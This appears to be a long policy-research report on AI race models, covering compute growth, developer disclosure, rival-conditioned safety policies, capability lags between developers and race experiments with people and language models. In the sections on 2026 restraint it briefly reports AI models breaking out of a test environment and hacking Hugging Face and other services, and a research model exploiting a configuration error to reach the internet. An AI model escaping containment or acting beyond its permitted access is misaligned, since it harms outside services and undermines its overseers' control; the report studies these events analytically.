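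The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year and reached the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by 2025, according to Fudan University. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, 2026) covers new chips rather than total capacity. It estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only 2.5-fold a year from 2024, so the growth rate depends on the period measured. Gan assumes that a developer's computing power doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year, which is faster than all of these rates except the one for 2023.

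Almost any race model can accommodate growth in computing power, and so can a model with no race, since a monopolist would also buy more chips if customers wanted more AI. The growth is mainly useful for setting an input. It is also a reason not to directly apply Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises risk. The pool for AI has grown every year, and private investment rose 127.5% in 2025 alone. Anyone who applies the result to AI would have to show that a new competitor takes money from existing developers instead of attracting new money.

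### What developers reveal

The claim that AI developers are becoming more secretive usually rests on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, so the index supports the claim if the comparison starts in 2024 but not if it starts in 2023. The average also depends on which companies the index includes. In 2025 IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14, so replacing one with the other in a sample of ten would move the average by about eight points.

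Nearly all leading developers publish results on capability tests, but few publish results on tests of safety or fairness. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only leading model in the AI Index's comparison with more than two such results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how many parameters their models have or how much data they trained them on. These findings come from a single survey, but anyone can check them against the documents developers publish with their models.

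Competitors can see roughly how capable each other's released systems are, but not how much care went into them. This fits neither extreme version of Armstrong's model, in which teams either know nothing about anyone's capability or know everything.

Outsiders can't see systems that are still in development. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that an upcoming model called Astra might have a critical level of ability to carry out cyberattacks, a view it had reached on 7 August. The gap between internal and released models is not new, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Many people believe the gap is widening, but showing this would require comparable dates from several developers over several years, so only the gap's existence belongs on the list of established facts.

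The gap is evidence against models in which rivals observe each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh allow for secrecy in one version of their model, but they assume that an internal capability creates profit and risk only once the firm deploys it. OpenAI's experience contradicts the assumption about risk. In September 2026 one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Models should therefore have risk begin when a developer starts training or testing a system.

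### Safety policies that mention rivals

Leading developers have written policies on how they will handle dangerous capabilities. One shared element, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before suitable safeguards are ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it.

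The April 2025 version of that framework also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a system with high-risk capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* confirmed that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of the company's approach, although OpenAI said in August that it would revise it.

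These clauses count against models in which each team chooses its safety level once and never responds to the others. Suppose three developers have safety levels of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the first two have a clause like OpenAI's. If their other conditions are met, both may lower their levels to just above 0.3, so the least careful developer determines the minimum for the other two. A modeller could easily add such a rule to a simulation. But the clause only permits a developer to relax its safeguards, so a tester needs a dated case of a developer using it before treating it as evidence of how developers behave.

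### Restraint in 2026

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing on 12 September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI among those who agreed, and Fudenberg and Koh add Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) cautioned that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

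OpenAI interrupted some of its training twice. The first interruption followed an incident in July, when its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced the pause in August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported. OpenAI said that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

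The second pause came after the research model gained internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* dates that access to 20 September. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, had teams of AI agents attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. It launched many products on 29 September, during the pause, and was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

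These interruptions lasted about 25 days in total. If all progress had stopped for that long, OpenAI would have missed a gain of about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at the usual rate of 15 points a year. The interruptions are still evidence against models in which a developer always trains at full speed. Gan's model of three labs can't represent them because each lab chooses a constant share of computing power for research. The teams in Armstrong's model can't pause either, because they make only a single choice.

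Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for a pause, because a leader in its pacing equilibrium sometimes stops until safety research or its rival catches up. The leader keeps earning profits while it waits, which fits OpenAI's product launches. But a simpler explanation is that OpenAI stopped for private reasons. It had just had two security failures that could have led to lawsuits and lost customers, so it had reason to stop and make repairs even if it cared nothing about a shared catastrophe. The American and Soviet space programmes also stopped flying crews after fatal accidents.

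To tell these explanations apart, testers should look for a pause that no incident preceded, or that continues after the developer finishes its repairs. Checking whether competitors slowed down at the same time would help less, because followers keep racing under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy too.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, published on 29 September, is weaker evidence of restraint. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the one-page document, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI broadly. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. Basu reports that it calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of AI development.

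The Accord is equally consistent with a model in which everyone races and one in which developers hold back, because a fast developer gives up very little by signing it. It therefore fails the fourth test. The Accord could still matter if the audits made developers spend more on safety. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, making every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety, five times the assumed level, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. The chance falls to 4.1% if the labs also coordinate the pace of their research.

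### Whether words count as behaviour

A developer benefits when its competitors slow down, so it has a reason to endorse a slowdown whatever it plans to do itself. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer will slow down. Suppose also that developers that intend to slow down would endorse a slowdown 95% of the time, and those that intend to race would do so 80% of the time. An endorsement would then raise the observer's estimate only to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.64), or 23%.

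An action that sets a developer back can be much more informative. If 60% of developers that intend to slow down would accept a six-month delay, compared with 10% of those that intend to race, then seeing a developer accept one raises the probability that it intends to slow down from 20% to 60%. The four September endorsements came within hours of one another in response to the same appeal, so a tester should record them as one event.

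Statements deserve more weight when somebody can punish the speaker for a false one. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits, so Anthropic's warning to prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is better evidence of its beliefs than a post on social media. A written rule also becomes more credible if the company later follows it even when doing so hurts its business. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during the development of models with critical capabilities. The company cited Astra's possible critical capabilities as one reason for the August slowdown, which is modest evidence that the policy affects its behavior.

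Even non-binding statements can change behaviour in some models. In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where racing and pacing are both equilibria, a public call to slow down could change what each firm expects of the other, but it should have no effect where racing is the only equilibrium. The statements of 12 September are therefore most useful as the starting point for a test. If developers' largest training runs keep growing at the old pace over the following year, the statements probably changed little, although the comparison would have to allow for chip shortages and delayed data centres.

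### The facts that remain

Seven facts are strong enough to use, some of them only provisionally.

| Fact | Kind of model it counts against | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| More than one developer has held the lead since 2024 | An early lead settles the race, or followers only copy | Two capability measures, which disagree about who led; few clear changes |
| Well-funded followers stay in and spend more: Meta's capital spending rose from $39 billion to $72 billion between 2024 and 2025 | Distant followers drop out | Mainly one company and its accounts |
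| Computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 or more a year | Rivals divide a fixed pool | Estimates by Fudan University's source, the AI Index, and by Epoch AI |
| Developers publish capability results but few safety results (2025) | Rivals know everything or nothing | One survey, checkable in developers' documents |
| Developers have stronger models internally than they have released (2022 and 2026) | Rivals see progress at once; risk begins at release | OpenAI's own account of two models |
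| Some safety policies allow weaker safeguards if a rival has weaker ones (2024 and 2025) | Each team chooses its safety level once | Two companies' written policies; not evidence of use |
| A leading developer interrupted frontier training twice, for about 25 days in total (2026) | Everyone always trains at full speed | Two events at one company, by its own account |

The news reports of the last fact all rely on OpenAI, so they amount to a single source. Outsiders could test the company's account by looking for delayed releases or a fall in electricity use at its data centres. The facts about internal models and interrupted training come partly from the same incidents, so a model of the race that reproduces both has not passed two fully independent tests.

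## Measuring how long leads last and how fast capability spreads

Several developers have led in AI since 2024, but a race model also needs estimates of how far behind the others were and how much they learned from the leader. Most published figures are lags, meaning the time since the leader had the follower's present capability. A government considering a pause instead needs to know how long a follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped. A follower with a seven-month lag could take seven months to catch up, but it could also take eighteen.

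### How a capability index works

To compute a lag, testers need a single scale for AI models released years apart. A single test can't provide this, because it can't separate the best models once they all score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines many tests, 41 at Epoch AI's latest count.

The index uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Each AI model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope a. The predicted score is

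1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If a model's capability equals a test's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model ten points above the test's difficulty should score 73%, and one 30 points above it should score 95%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the observed scores. The method can compare two models that never took the same test if a third model took a test with each. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, notes that it assumes nothing about how capabilities change over time, so any trend in the index comes from the scores.

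Epoch AI's capability scale has arbitrary units, set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. These scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, and five points near the bottom of the scale may not be the same improvement as five points near the top. Stretching part of the scale would change the gap in points between two models, but it would hardly affect a lag in time, which depends on the models' ranking and release dates.

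### Lag, gap and catch-up time

To measure how far Chinese models trail American ones, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on each day and finds the last day when the best American model scored no higher. The lag is the time between the two days. Scores within one point count as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

In mid-December 2025, for example, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with a score of 145.3. The first American model to beat that score by more than a point was OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 and came out on 16 April 2025, so the lag was eight months. The best American model in mid-December was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with a score of 154.0, so the capability gap was 8.7 points.

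A sudden advance by the leader immediately widens the gap in capability but doesn't change the lag in time. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated an index score of 161 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched in April 2026, and 155.5 for the best Chinese model in July. Mythos Preview didn't change the Chinese lag, because that lag is measured from the older American models that the Chinese model matched.

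scaling01 also projected when a Chinese model would reach 161. The central estimate was March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview, with a 90% range of about nine to 14 months. This forward-looking lag is closer to what a planner wants, but it still isn't a catch-up time. The projection continues a trend from years in which Chinese developers could learn from a stream of new American models, and a pause would cut off that stream.

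### How long a lead lasts

How long a lead lasts depends heavily on whether a tester tracks countries or developers. On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025 was American. Individual developers held the lead for much shorter periods. In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, first place passed between OpenAI and Google four times from August 2025 to April 2026, and one of Google's leads lasted two weeks.

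Only two of those four changes put the new leader more than a point ahead. Even so, a model of rival companies should allow the leader to change within months, while a model of two countries could reasonably keep the same leader for a few years. A modeller who assumes that companies' leads last as long as countries' leads would greatly overstate how secure a leading company is.

### Why the estimates disagree

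Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied on user votes on Arena, where Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at front-end coding, the work of building the visible part of a website. scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index.

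A follower has a different lag for each ability, and an index averages these lags using weights that may not suit the decision at hand. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and to tasks in which a model acts as an agent, and Kimi K3 was good at these. It did worse at research-level mathematics, where it trailed an American model that was seven months old. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, found that it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A government worried about cyberattacks should therefore use the lag in cyber skills.

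Developers' own results usually make the lag look shorter than outside tests do. According to its developer's figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) tested it in April and put the lag at about eight months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public. On a public mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92%. On a private test of translating programs between programming languages, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Anthropic's scored 60%.

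Part of that difference probably comes from contamination, since public questions can end up in training data and developers can train on close imitations of them. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download, were roughly eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six on public ones. Private tests can exaggerate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty installation would lower the models' scores.

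The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. Epoch AI found that open models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. It re-estimated the index many times on random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model to have the higher score, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores was eight points, which is 6.4 months of progress at the frontier's usual rate of 15 points a year.

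Some headlines give the American lead as a percentage, which doesn't measure a lag in time. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the 2.7% lead in March 2026 came from Arena scores of 1,503 and 1,464. A 39-point difference means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Arena could add 1,000 points to every score without changing any prediction, but the same lead would then be 1.6%. The article compares the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023, but those were differences in test scores, so the comparison doesn't show how far the gap has closed. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% for October. A tester can't convert any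 of these percentages into months without the underlying scores and their history.

The main estimates in months are as follows.

| Source | Follower | Lag in months | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) | General index, scores within a point count as equal |
| Epoch AI | Open models, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule | General index, 5% rule |
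| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 | Tests in five fields, some private |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 | Epoch AI's index, preliminary score |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 | Artificial Analysis index |

A range of four to eight months is defensible for the lead in general capability. The estimate of 1.2 to 1.6 months is shorter because it uses an index weighted towards the follower's strengths.

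### Whether the lag is shrinking

Estimates of whether leads are shrinking are even less certain than estimates of how long they last. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. The time roughly halved with each era. Open models needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 to 6 months to match the models that began the current era of AI agents. But this trend rests on only three data points, and the analysts chose the eras and tests after seeing what had happened.

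Open models' lag in cyber skills also shrank. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On Epoch AI's general index, the estimated lag grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

Estimates from late 2026 don't suggest that the lag is about to disappear. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind on cyber skills in October. In September, open models were about seven months behind at reasoning from photographs of furniture assembly. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. That figure is a warning about the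 future, so it doesn't belong in a table of measurements.

Extending a short trend can produce a wrong forecast. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin extrapolated open models' shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index until it reached zero. On 3 December, the best open models were still some months behind.

### Errors in the measurements

Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new test results arrive, which can change the measured lag for a past date. In its December 2025 data, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, well below o3. By May 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 had risen to 146.5 and o3 to 147.3, close enough to count as equal. On the revised scores, GPT-5, from August 2025, was the first American model clearly better than DeepSeek-V3.2. The lag for mid-December 2025 therefore falls from eight months to just over four, although the models themselves had not changed.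 Testers who plan a backtest should save the index as it stood at the time, because later versions contain information a forecaster would not have had.

Uncertainty about a single model's score can change the estimated lag by months. For Kimi K3, scaling01 gave a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. Compared with Epoch AI's scores for American models, a score at the bottom of that interval would put Kimi K3 about seven months behind, and a score at the top would put it about three months behind.

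Unreleased models add a bias that more testing can't remove. If both sides always released their models immediately, the measured lag would equal the real one. Otherwise,

real lag = measured lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

Cloutier and colleagues estimate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days (3.7 months) passed before the public release of Fable 5, a closely related model. If a follower's public releases lag by five months and it takes one month to release its own models, its real lag is 7.7 months (5 + 3.7 − 1). The correction applies only if the leader's delay is unusually long compared with the follower's, so testers need release delays for both.

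Finally, followers have not yet matched some milestones, and leaving these out makes followers look faster than they are. Suppose a leader has reached five milestones. Followers matched two of them, after four and six months, and the other three have gone unmatched for nine, ten and twelve months. The median of the two completed lags is five months, but the median of all five must be at least nine. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and their methods for estimating survival times would work here too.

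### One lag, many catch-up times

Even a perfectly measured lag would leave catch-up time uncertain. Let the leader's capability rise by 1 unit a month. The follower gains u units a month from its own research, plus δ units for each unit of the gap G between them. The second part is diffusion, as in the constant-speed version of Gan's pause model. The gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = 1 − u − δG

and stays constant when δG = 1 − u. Because the leader advances one unit a month, a gap of seven units is also a lag of seven months. A steady seven-month lag therefore requires δ = (1 − u)/7. Any value of u between 0 and 1 fits, as long as δ takes the matching value.

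If the leader halts, the follower goes on gaining u + δG a month. Solving the equation gives a catch-up time of

(1/δ) × ln(1 + 7δ/u)

The table applies this to three followers, each with a steady seven-month lag. The last two columns show what the lag would be one year after a policy took effect if the leader kept advancing.

| Own research (u) | Diffusion rate (δ) | Catch-up time if the leader halts | Lag a year after diffusion rate halves | Lag a year after own research falls by 20% |
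|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.014 | 7.4 months | 7.6 months | 9.0 months |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 9.7 months | 9.4 months | 7.8 months |
| 0.1 | 0.129 | 17.9 months | 10.8 months | 7.1 months |

Nobody could tell these followers apart by their lag alone until conditions changed. But chip restrictions would do more to slow the first, and tighter laboratory security would do more to slow the third.

Uncertainty about the lag widens the range further. With lags of four to eight months and diffusion shares of 10% to 90%, catch-up time ranges from 4.2 to 20.5 months. With an eight-month lag, catch-up time exceeds the flip value of 6.89 months in Gan's pause example at any diffusion share, but with a four-month lag it does so only if diffusion supplies at least just over 70% of the follower's progress.

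The equation itself may also be wrong. It assumes that a follower copies faster when the gap is larger. Suppose instead that the follower does no research and reproduces whatever the leader did seven months ago. Its lag is also seven months, but it would catch up exactly seven months after the leader halted, whereas in the equation a follower with no research of its own would never fully catch up. Testers therefore need to know how copying works as well as how much of it there is. Some delay is realistic, because a developer that learns of a new method still has to do a training run, which might take three months.

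### Separating copying from research

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) distinguishes two ways that capabilities spread. Developers can work out how a rival's innovation was done, or they can train their own models on the outputs of the rival's models, which people in the industry loosely call distillation. In an example of the first, a team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but doubts that this makes up for the roughly tenfold advantage of the leading American companies.

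The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. If they could copy everything they needed, they would have little reason to run so many experiments. This is evidence that u is well above zero, although they may need some of the experiments to work out what their rivals did. Kimi K3's lead in front-end coding also suggests that u is above zero, since a follower can't overtake the leader by copying alone. None of this evidence is precise enough to put a number on u.

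A better test would use abilities that the leader keeps to itself. American developers block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a follower that relies on copying outputs should be further behind on cyber tasks than on others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* presents Kimi K3's poor cyber results as support for accusations that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models.

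That inference is reasonable but weak. American models had just made a sudden advance in cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, so any follower would have looked far behind. Moonshot may also have cared less about cyber skills, and it published no results on them. Epoch AI later estimated lags of six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven for furniture assembly. These similar lags are hard to reconcile with the copying explanation, because nobody restricts help with furniture assembly. A stronger study would track one developer's lag in both restricted and unrestricted abilities, before and after the restriction began.

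Researchers could also test for copying by using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, and Fable 5, which has nearly the same index score but wasn't released to the public until June. If followers began to improve faster in April, they were probably responding to the news that such a model was possible. If they sped up only after June, that would suggest they needed access to Fable 5's outputs. Researchers would have to allow for the months a new training run takes, and for other advances in the same period.

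Short pauses by the leader reveal very little about whether followers advance by copying or by their own research. When the leader halts in the equation, all three followers start closing the gap by one unit a month. Three months later, the remaining gaps are 4.1, 4.3 and 4.5 units. The largest difference between followers, 0.4 units, equals about half a point on Epoch AI's index, far less than the margin of error on one model's score. OpenAI's interruptions in 2026 lasted about 25 days in total and its American rivals kept going, so we can't use those interruptions to distinguish copying from research.

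Testers can also use ordinary changes in the gap to separate diffusion from the follower's own research. Suppose a follower gains 0.8 units a month when the gap is 4 units, and 1.2 units a month when it is 10. The extra 6 units of gap add 0.4 units of progress a month, so δ is about 0.067. At the smaller gap, diffusion then accounts for 0.27 of the 0.8 units, which leaves 0.53 for the follower's own research. Two observations at different gaps are enough to find both unknowns, provided the follower's own research speed stayed the same.

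Random errors in the scores can produce this pattern even without copying. Suppose a follower advances three units in three months, but its first score is two units too low and its second is accurate. The gap at the start looks two units larger than it was, and the follower appears to gain five units instead of three. Over many such periods, large gaps would seem to cause fast progress, and testers would overestimate δ. To avoid this, testers can measure the starting gap with one set of tests and the follower's later progress with another.

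## Testing assumptions about behaviour in experiments

A developer's lag measures how far behind it is, but not how being behind changes its behaviour. Researchers can't settle this from the record of real races, because followers also differ from leaders in money and staff, and a developer may be ahead because it took risks. In an experiment, researchers can assign risk, position and information at random and hold everything else constant. If players who start behind take more risks than players who start ahead, the difference must be due to their position.

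### A race between pairs of strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between a Safe move of 1 step and an Unsafe move of 1.5 steps. An Unsafe move immediately earned 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while a Safe move earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

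Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split them. Only the winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The table shows what a player who made the same move in every round could expect to earn, in units.

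| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a maximum of 10%, choosing Unsafe gives a player a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At the higher maximums, the best reply is to match the rival, and both players do much better if both choose Safe.

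Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They predicted that people would play Safe more often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The regressions covered 338 people in 172 pairs. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both maximums. But with 105 people in one group and 136 in the other, the experiment could have missed a true difference of about six percentage points in either direction.

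The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. It played Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than the 60% group in a direct comparison. But the two groups played months apart, and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference is not significant in regressions that control for nationality and other personal traits.

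### What the exploratory analysis found

After the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked at how play developed within each race. The clearest pattern was that people responded to their rival's last move. When a player was level with their rival and had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then do so about 65% of the time.

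The evidence on position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about 34%. But for players who had just played Unsafe, adding up the coefficients of the same regression shows that each step behind lowered those odds, by 16% if the rival had played Safe and by 19% if the rival had played Unsafe.

Even the 34% result depends on the choice of regression. Its p-value is 0.048 when the regression includes each player's first move and 0.113 when it doesn't. In the type of regression the researchers had registered, the p-values are 0.064 for position and 0.057 for the rival's last move, so neither is significant at the usual 5% level.

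The researchers chose these exploratory analyses after seeing the data, so a p-value of 0.048 is hard to interpret. A model's passes are hard to interpret for the same reason if its owner sees the output before choosing which patterns to test. The researchers also did not assign positions during the race. Players inclined to play Unsafe tend to get ahead by playing it, which could hide part of a real effect of being behind. It is reasonable to think that people respond to a rival's risk-taking, but the effect of falling behind is still a hypothesis for a new experiment to test.

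Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model with four kinds of player. One always plays Safe, one always plays Unsafe, and the other two start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. Strategies that earn more tend to spread. The model reproduces the differences between the groups, but this is hardly independent support for the model, because the researchers chose the strategies to match the regression results and then fitted the model to the same data.

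In the best fit, earnings barely matter. A player has a 62% chance of copying somebody who earned 50 units more, which is not much above 50%. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the model's main reference setting, where earnings matter much more, the predicted rates of Unsafe play are 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% at the three risk levels. The actual rates were 64%, 56% and 56%.

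### Trying harder and taking risks

Older experiments measured how hard people try in a race. In *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment* (2002), the economist David Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, in which leaders make more effort than followers. Leaders in the experiment invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and investment mostly didn't respond to the gap between players as predicted. Players who were level did invest more near the end, as predicted. But investment generally rose as players progressed, for reasons Zizzo couldn't explain, so the increase may not have been a response to the rival.

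In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) assigned starting positions, which makes their evidence on position stronger. Their 94 participants played 470 races to a target of 16 points. In each round, a player could buy zero, one or two points, and both players gained an extra point if both invested. Players who were level bought about 1.7 points a round, leaders 1.5 and followers 0.9. Those who started ahead won about 95% of the time. In theory, a follower two points behind should quit at once, but the averages suggest many kept going.

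Both experiments' results can be right because followers faced different incentives. In Kassab and Xie's race, followers paid for speed and lost that money if they lost the race. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, speed paid immediately, and only a winner faced the risk. A real follower might therefore cut its research budget while taking more risks with what remained. It might also do the opposite, since disk drive makers innovated more when they were behind. A race model with a single setting for how followers respond can't represent these combinations.

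Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which players could do joint research. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finishing line. A pact to slow AI development could break down in the same way if its members believed they were close to a decisive prize.

### Language models as simulated players

Language models can play thousands of races cheaply, so researchers may want to use them in place of people. In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, tested whether this works by giving the same game to seven models. These were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and three of Google's Gemini Flash models. They also trained a program to predict each group's next move and measured how much the program relied on each piece of information.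 The table compares people with four of the models.

| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Weight on rival's last move | Weight on gap | Weight on maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% | 22% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% | 14% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% | 40% |

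GPT-5.4-nano almost matched the human average, but its moves depended little on its rival's. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its rival much as people did, but played Unsafe far less often. People also varied more. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. Human sequences appeared in all eleven, whereas 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's fell into two.

A researcher who had used Gemini-3-Flash instead of people would probably have reached the wrong conclusion about the effect of risk. When the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%, the model's Unsafe rate fell from 72% to 54%, as the registered hypothesis predicted, but people's rate stayed the same. This may be a common problem. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a comparison of language models with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81%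 of the main effects, but also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

The instructions given to simulated players can also change the results. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk preference had almost no relation to how they played. Adjusting such descriptions until the simulated players match the human average amounts to fitting another parameter.

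*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that adding randomness to identical LLM players only spreads their choices around the same typical strategy, leaving them less varied than people. Mixing differently configured players narrowed that gap but didn't close it. Models can also match people less closely as a game continues. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models with groups of students in simulated political crises. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second.

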